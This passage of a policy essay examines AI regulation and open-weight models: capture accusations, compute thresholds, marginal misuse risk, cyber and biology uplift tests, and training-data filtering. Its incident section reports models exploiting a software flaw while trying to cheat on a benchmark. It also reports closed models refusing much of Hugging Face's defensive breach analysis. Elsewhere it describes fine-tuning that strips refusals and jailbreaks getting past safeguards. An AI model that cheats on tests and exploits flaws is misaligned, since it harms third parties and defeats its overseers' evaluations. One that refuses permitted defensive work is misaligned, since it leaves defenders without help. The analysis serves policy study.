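Jamison and Yu assumed a penalty for opening a frontier model and chose the penalty's size to fit developers' behaviour. Their data include no closed models, so they could not observe a developer deciding to keep its weights private. OpenAI's practice of publishing only weaker models fits the assumption, as does Meta's decision to close its flagship. Moonshot is harder to explain, because it published K3 within about three months of the frontier. Half marks for licensing would lower K3's score on their openness index by only 0.08, but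 the licence restricts the hosts that could take the most revenue from Moonshot.

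## Whether safety rules favour the largest developers

A closed developer can hurt its rivals by cutting prices, but it gives up revenue to do so. Persuading the government to adopt safety rules that rivals struggle to meet might cost it less. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of doing this. In October 2025 he said the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

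Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes the argument that Anthropic plays up the risks of AI, the government responds with strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, and startups and open-source models drop out. Rules can have this effect because an audit that costs every developer the same takes a much larger share of a small company's revenue. Rules that require developers to monitor users or recall faulty models can also exclude those that have published their weights, since they cannot do either, however much money they have.

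Sacks also objects to the delay he expects while models wait for approval. He calls the agency Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices known for their queues. Large developers would lose money too, but they could keep selling their older models, while a startup with a single model would earn nothing from it until it was approved. If Vercel is right that a model has a half-life of about six weeks, even the 30-day examination that Hassabis proposes would use up much of the model's best selling time.

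Amodei replied in August 2026 that the effect of regulation depends on what is in it. He wrote that Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies down "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or training costs.

### The cost of an audit

Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for an independent safety audit that costs $2 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $10 million would spend 20% of its revenue on the audit, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.01%. The large developer might benefit despite the expense, because some of its competitors would have to close or stop training models.

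A revenue threshold removes most of the disadvantage to smaller developers. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same figure. A $2 million audit would cost a company just above that threshold 0.4% of its revenue, while a company with $10 million in revenue would not need one. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that it supported California's exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. Smaller developers whose models exceed SB 53's computing threshold still have to publish basic information and report serious incidents, but that costs much less than an audit.

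The exemption covers companies that earn less than $500 million, whether or not their models are open-weight. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba earn far more, so they do not qualify even when they give a model away. A startup just below the threshold could publish an equally capable model with few checks. Lawmakers could narrow that gap without hurting small firms by having a public agency pay to test their models.

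Differences between states also add to the cost. If three states each required their own $2 million audit, a company with $10 million in revenue would spend 60% of its revenue on audits. A single federal standard would therefore help small developers as well as large ones, though a weak one could leave the public worse protected than the state laws it replaced.

### Where to put the computing threshold

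Many AI laws also define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetical steps. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs. Sacks attacked that choice the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he criticised the figure again on 30 November, and that it is about one-hundredth of the computation used to train today's leading models.

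A rough calculation supports him on the size of the gap. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and rents for roughly $2 an hour. At those rates, training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The California and New York figures in the table come from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece.

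| Training computation | Illustrative cost of the final run | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOPs | $14 million | EU AI Act and Anthropic's draft bill |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | $140 million | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
| 10²⁷ FLOPs | $1.4 billion | Estimate for today's leading models |

But a computing threshold is less of a burden if a law combines it with a financial one. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 also used 10²⁵ FLOPs, but covered only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A startup that spent $14 million on training would have been exempt. Sacks's objection is a good one if a law has no financial condition, because the law would then reach companies far from the frontier.

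Any fixed computing threshold will also go out of date. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that thresholds may become less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. A threshold can miss a capable model such as DeepSeek V3, on which DeepSeek built R1. A common estimate of training computation multiplies a model's active parameters by its training tokens and then by six. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a third of the lowest threshold in the table.

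The research institute LawAI, in comments on a report for California's government, pointed out that thresholds can cover models they should exclude, miss models they should cover, or both. It wanted regulators to have a way to update them and noted that California's failed SB 1047 had largely lacked one. The power to update thresholds would answer part of Sacks's complaint, since an agency could raise them as training became cheaper. It would also give large developers a chance to lobby over the thresholds every year.

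### Duties that a published model cannot meet

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some requirements, but not for their most capable models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act normally requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

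The exemption ends when a model counts as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, although a developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold because of their capabilities or reach. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, crossed the threshold in 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs by the same estimate. An open-weight developer therefore tends to lose the exemption at about the point where its models begin to compete with the best closed ones.

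It then has four further duties, and publishing the weights makes some of them much harder:

- **Evaluating the model.** An open-weight developer can do this before release as well as a closed one can.
- **Assessing and reducing systemic risks.** The developer can add safeguards before release, but afterwards it cannot make users install a correction.
- **Tracking and reporting serious incidents.** It can report what it learns from the news or from users, but it has no record of what people do with downloaded copies.
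- **Protecting the model from cyberattack.** Securing the weights against theft makes little sense once anyone can download them.

Regulators can interpret these duties generously. They could accept thorough tests before release in place of later monitoring, or ask a developer to offer a new model through its own API for some weeks before publishing the weights. Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 11 days after it announced the model. A longer interval would give outsiders more time to find dangerous uses while Moonshot could still switch the model off.

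The Act also does not treat every downloadable model as open source. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission. Kimi K3's licence has special terms for large hosting companies, so it would probably be excluded regardless of the model's risk.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, took more account of what an open-weight developer can do. It required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the final version applied this only to copies under the developer's control. Many supporters of open models still opposed the bill because they feared liability for what others did with a release. The two measures differ in how much they require of a developer that no longer controls its model, and this difference matters more to open-weight developers than the price of an audit.

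### What the developers asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license the development of models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety standards. Critics saw this as an attempt to shut out OpenAI's competitors. But a few days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's leaders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licences or audits. Small developers would therefore have needed a regulator's permission only if they tried to reach the frontier.

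The debate over SB 1047 a year later does not fit the claim that large developers push for costly rules. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and more than $100 million to train, so it would have applied to few companies besides the largest. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, including fewer powers for the state to act before harm occurred. After lawmakers accepted many of these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

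OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 is better evidence for the critics. It described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state, and compared it to Huawei. In its plan for export rules, OpenAI proposed that allied countries ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. The company then said it was not trying to stop people using models such as DeepSeek, but wanted countries that bought American chips to keep risky Chinese technology out of their data centres. Even on that narrower reading, OpenAI was asking the government to help keep a cheaper competitor out of part of the market. But by July 2026, Brockman was speaking against a ban on Chinese models.

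OpenAI has usually asked for less domestic regulation than Anthropic. Axios reports that the two companies backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. A company that wanted to exclude small rivals through compliance costs would have had more reason to support the stricter version, unless it exempted those rivals.

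OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state rules. Its blueprint came out on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision. LawAI describes a similar trade in Congress, where the Republican Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. He found Lori Trahan, who said that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to act. They introduced the bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

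### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill exposed the company to a complaint nearly opposite to Sacks's. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft required outside evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk but let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That would make the bill a poor safety measure, but it would also make compliance cheaper for small developers.

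The draft also made it difficult to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

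Anthropic's draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and bar states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought it would make court orders against dangerous models harder to get. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act overall, but thought the draft had better rules on company security and on AI systems that escape containment.

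Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended parts of the draft, saying that its risk threshold came from California law and that a power to halt models needed protection against abuse. But he agreed to revise the language on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Cimino wrote that states should keep a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. That could be the most important line in the reply for an open-weight developer, because a state that required developers to be able to shut down every copy would in effect ban publishing weights, though a state that copied the wording of SB 1047 would not.

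### The powers Amodei proposed in November

In the essay he published on 30 November, along with the news of Anthropic's training delay, Amodei went much further than the draft bill. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test frontier models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could then block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

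He also reversed the draft's approach to the states. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. Companies that followed the new rules would still be liable for harm under existing law, so they would not get the protection from lawsuits that large developers often seek in return for compliance.

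Most of these requirements would treat open and closed developers alike, because a company can assess and test a model before publishing it. A requirement to protect a model's weights could treat them very differently. Amodei wants an agency to block models above set capability levels unless they meet matching safety and security requirements, and his proposals include having testers try to break through a developer's protection of its weights. If the agency made such protection a condition of deployment, no developer could publish the weights of a model covered by the condition. If it required protection only for models that a company chose to keep private, open releases could continue. Amodei has said that he wants rules that leave room for open weights, and the wording of this condition would be a good test of whether they do.

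Bullock praised the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he points out that the only federal bill the company has promoted is the October draft, and argues that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He says Anthropic could easily prove him wrong by saying publicly whether it supports a bill that contains what Amodei describes.

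Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, worry about a different kind of capture from the one Sacks fears, in which official testing lets companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". They argue that nobody can yet test reliably for a model's future dangers. A single rule could justify both fears, because an audit could be expensive enough to burden a startup and still too superficial to catch a dangerous model.

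Hot Air suggests that the evaluators would favour Anthropic because many of them come from a safety movement with close financial and personal ties to the company. The article gives no example of such favouritism, and mixes its argument with gossip about the people involved. But the conflict of interest is worth guarding against, since an evaluator with the same access as an OpenAI or Meta employee would see valuable secrets. A licensing body could refuse evaluators whom a competitor had recently funded or employed.

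### The suspension of Fable 5

American officials took a model off the market in June 2026 without needing any of the proposed laws. They had already asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, apparently because of its cyber capabilities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described an essay by Amodei arguing that Trump's executive order did not go far enough and that testing should be mandatory. Two days later, Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the administration placed export controls on them. Masnick (2026) writes that a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) had prompted the controls, and that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, had told the government about it.

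Fable 5 had been on sale for no more than about a week. The restriction was temporary, but it led the British government to study how losing access to American models would harm the country, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises. Z.ai used the suspension to advertise its open-weight GLM-5.2.

The episode shows that safety controls can hurt a leading closed developer and help its open-weight competitors. It does not show that Anthropic's own proposals are neutral, since Anthropic had not asked for export controls on its models. Constantin (2026) complains in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic defended itself in June with the same argument as the open-weights letter, then declined to sign the letter.

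The suspension may also explain why Anthropic's October draft sets a high bar for blocking models. Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from an unpredictable government. Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse a blocking power, but thinks the government should have a formal power to halt a model immediately, with a quick appeal to the courts afterwards. He notes that the government already acts before it argues its case, but without a proper procedure.

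The US government's plans for Chinese open-weight models were even less settled. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said these models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own. The requirement would also be hard to enforce against developers in China, so the duties would fall on the American companies that host or use their weights, many of which are the startups that Sacks says he wants to protect.

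### What self-interest proves

Anthropic and OpenAI both have reasons to want rules that hold back cheaper competitors, but a company can support a good rule out of self-interest. Kahn compares AI rules with food-safety rules, which large restaurant chains probably find easier to follow than family businesses do. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its residents are better off with the rules. The comparison works for audits, where a bigger company has an advantage but a small one can still comply. It works less well for open weights, because an AI rule could require something that is impossible once a developer releases its weights, and restaurants face no comparable requirement.

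A rule can have a real safety benefit and still treat some competitors unfairly. For example, requiring developers to monitor all users might prevent some attacks, but it would exclude every open-weight developer. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers capability thresholds the right way to protect smaller developers, but doubts that AI companies should set them alone. It also thinks capability tests are easier to justify in law than rules that single out openness.

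The developers' record partly supports Sacks's charge. OpenAI fought SB 1047 and chose the lighter Massachusetts bill, and Anthropic proposed exemptions for startups. These actions would be unlikely if large developers were mainly trying to burden small ones with compliance costs. The charge is stronger where a company asks for action against particular competitors, as OpenAI did with Chinese models in 2025. It is also stronger in the case of open-weight developers with large revenues or models near the frontier, because the exemptions for small firms do not protect them.

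Lawmakers who distrust the largest developers could keep mandatory testing and still remove much of those companies' advantage. A public agency could pay for the tests, set and revise the thresholds, and judge an open-weight developer by what it did before release. The rules would still not be neutral if the agency considered a model's weights too dangerous to release. The developer could sell access to the model from closed servers, so only companies whose business depends on releasing weights would lose their market.

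## Whether open weights add to misuse risk or strengthen defence

An agency deciding whether a model's weights are too dangerous to publish has to compare what attackers could do with them to what they can do without them. Researchers call the difference marginal risk. If people can already get the same help from a search engine, a closed model or an older open-weight model, releasing the weights adds little danger. Tests from 2025 and 2026 provide fairly clear evidence on cyberattacks, where the best open-weight models were a few months behind closed ones, but much weaker evidence on biology, where the possible harm is greatest.

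### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to measure the marginal risk of open models against a baseline of closed models and older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
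3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most of it had not clearly assessed marginal risk. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

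The answer also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already released, and notes that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success with a search engine alone, and each of ten successive models adds half a percentage point. The tenth model adds only half a point to the risk from the ninth, but it brings the chance of success to 7%, more than triple the chance with a search engine. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends setting a limit on tolerable risk before measuring what each release adds.

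Developers can make the same mistake when they compare their safeguards with those of their competitors, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows them to do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that a company may wrongly conclude that it can relax its safeguards without increasing total risk. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using a model, whatever competitors do.

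People also disagree about what counts as available. A closed model may be able to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) while its developer blocks most requests for one. An equally capable open model adds nothing if testers count everything the closed model can do with its safeguards off, but it may add a lot if they count only what the public can get from the closed model. Jailbreaks defeat some safeguards, so the right baseline is probably between the two.

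Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained test versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares these versions with OpenAI's closed o3 and with Chinese open-weight models. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points more than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model did not reach the company's "High" danger level even after this training, and that another open model already came close to the retrained model's scores on most of the biology tests.

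The comparison could mislead in both directions. OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models, so it underestimated them and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But it also used a version of o3 that had its refusals removed and was not on sale, which it treated as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. A comparison with the o3 that customers could use would have made gpt-oss look more dangerous.

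### The gap in cyber capabilities

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or attacking a website. They then tried to break through a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

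CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, ran its own tests on GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science and software as well as cybersecurity.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks (UK) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (UK) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
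| Simulated network attack (UK) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (US) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (US) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured open models as six to ten months behind closed ones in cyber capability, so open models had been catching up. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one, because nobody was defending it and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. But AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared.

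Price also affects marginal risk, because a cheap model lets an attacker try more often. At the developers' list prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model, and repeated attempts do not help with a step the model cannot do at all.

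*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code the attacker chooses, but the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

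These figures support opposite conclusions about K3, depending on the baseline. Compared with GLM-5.2, K3 gave attackers a noticeably stronger model to download. Compared with the best American models, it added no new capability, but the agencies had switched off those models' outer safeguards for the test. The public versions of the American models have those safeguards, while K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive work.

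### What beginners could do in a laboratory

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Such results have raised fears that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cautions that automated tests, such as a set of 322 virology questions, do not capture the back-and-forth of real misuse. An uplift trial comes closer because it compares people with and without access to a model.

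*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that the researchers describe as the largest public one of this kind. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were turned off.

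Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

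The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not make a beginner competent in a laboratory within weeks. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, since only nine people finished the core tasks and the plausible range of effects includes more than doubling the chance of success at a typical task. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who might know which questions to ask and notice wrong answers. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

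The participants used capable closed models without outside filters, which is close to what open weights offer. The best open-weight models are now more capable than the models in the trial. GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, several months after the trial ended. The 2025 result therefore cannot show that today's open-weight models are safe in this respect, and Hong and colleagues want further laboratory tests as models and their users improve.

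### How well refusals hold

Developers of open-weight models also train them to refuse dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. It never refused during ten exploit-development tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

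CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its testers used only prompts. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss so that it refused almost no unsafe requests, without making it less capable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of models without safeguards are already on Hugging Face, so most attackers would not have to do the retraining themselves.

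Refusal training can still stop a casual user, and it protects people who use the model through a host that runs the original version. But it should count for little when a regulator estimates what a determined attacker could do with published weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more durable safeguard would be to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version they used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove from the data for the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

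O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. None of the defences they tested stopped an attacker who combined retraining with supplied information.

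The filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological abilities.

Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need. To serve them too, a developer would have to train a second model, which is very expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a cheaper method from AE Studio and Anthropic. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it, while the rest of the model does so only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the modules, which the developer can later delete.

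With four sensitive subjects, one training run can produce 16 versions of a model, since each subject can be switched on or off. A developer could sell the full version to approved laboratories and publish the weights of a version without virology. This may be why Amodei mentioned the research when he wrote about making open models safer.

Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to predict text equally well. In an experiment with children's stories, the GRAM model scored 0.99 on a topic it had kept, so it predicted those stories almost as well as a fully trained ordinary model. On a deleted topic it scored 0.61, while a model that had never seen stories on that topic scored 0.65. The method also worked about as well as filtering in a larger model trained on real virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics texts.

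GRAM has not been shown to work on a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 560 times as many parameters as the largest GRAM model. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with much more data could recover some of the deleted ability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in Claude and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge to remove. That is probably a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in biology, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

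### The Hugging Face breach

Attack and defence require overlapping skills, so a model that can help an attacker can also help the victim. After intruders broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack because closed models would not do the work. Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks complained the same month that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 fixed.

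Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other organisations to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. But it adds that the company's experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an open one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own closed models were responsible. Axios reports that the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw while trying to cheat on a benchmark. An open-weight model helped the victim of the attack. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can shut the model down, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

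One incident cannot settle whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. The model Hugging Face used to analyse the logs also never refused CAISI's exploit tasks. The incident does show that a model several months behind the frontier can be good enough for important defensive work. It also shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, who have to submit real attack code, more than attackers who have found a way around them.

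Defence may be slower against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. A company can use a model to find a software flaw and might install a fix within days, whereas Amodei expects defence against a new virus to take years. The laboratory trial does not test this claim, because it measured what beginners could do with 2025 models, not how fast a society could respond to an attack. If Amodei is right, publishing a model with advanced biological abilities is more dangerous than publishing one with equally advanced cyber abilities. Filtering would then be especially useful, because a developer could leave out the virology and still publish the model.

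### How much time the lag gives defenders

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities and no working safeguards. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), took AISI's figures to mean that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and freely available models was shrinking.

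Suppose a closed developer builds a model that can find a new type of flaw in hospital software, and four months later an open model can do the same. If security teams get the closed model at once, they might need a month to find the flaw and write a fix, and hospitals might need three months to install it, finishing just as the open model arrives. If the developer waited two months before giving the security teams access, the hospitals would be exposed for two months. If the open model arrived after seven months instead of four, the hospitals would be safe even with that delay.

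If the lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview's skills in April 2026, open-weight models would have matched them roughly between August and November. In October, Barry estimated for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, at the longer end of the range, though that estimate was based on different tests.

A lag of four to seven months is much less useful in biology. If defence against a new virus takes years, that is not enough time to prepare for a specific threat. Regulators therefore have a stronger reason to test for biological capabilities before release than to rely on the lag.

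Even in cybersecurity, the lag only helps if closed developers let defenders use it. They can give trusted security teams early access, relax refusals for them and pass on the flaws their models find. In 2026 the American government asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. That may have kept a dangerous tool from some attackers, but it also meant that organisations without access had to prepare with weaker models, including open-weight ones that attackers could download too.

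## What concentrates AI capability in a few firms

A closed developer that decides who gets its strongest model first also decides who can prepare before other developers match it. That power is greater when few companies have such models. Access cut-offs, bans on distillation and acquisitions could all reduce the number of these companies, but training a frontier model takes so many chips that there might be few of them even without these tactics.

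The causes of concentration differ for sales, computing power and the strongest models, because a company can lead in one and lag in another. SpaceX has enough computing power to rent some to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with its own Grok. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, but its best open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models in December 2026.

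### How to measure concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration of sales with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares. Four companies with 25% each give 2,500 points, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated. Anthropic's 64% share of spending on the Vercel router in August 2026 contributed 4,096 points by itself, and its 32% share in November contributed 1,024.

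Analysts count computing power in chips, in the electricity that data centres draw, or in money. Each firm's total also depends on whether they credit the owner or the user. Anthropic uses a great deal of computing power but rents most of it, so the chips it rents from Google can count towards either firm's total.

The usual measures of concentration among the strongest models are the leader's margin over its followers on an index such as Epoch AI's and how long each leader stays ahead. Both cover only models that testers can access, so they miss any that a developer keeps private.

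### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Anthropic's prospectus has the best public figures supporting the argument that scale alone concentrates capability. The first version, of 26 October, disclosed $417 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that Anthropic made these commitments after the end of 2025, whereas UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* says they were in place by 31 December 2025. The later date fits better because Anthropic reached its current agreement with Amazon in April 2026 and its agreements with SpaceX between May and October.

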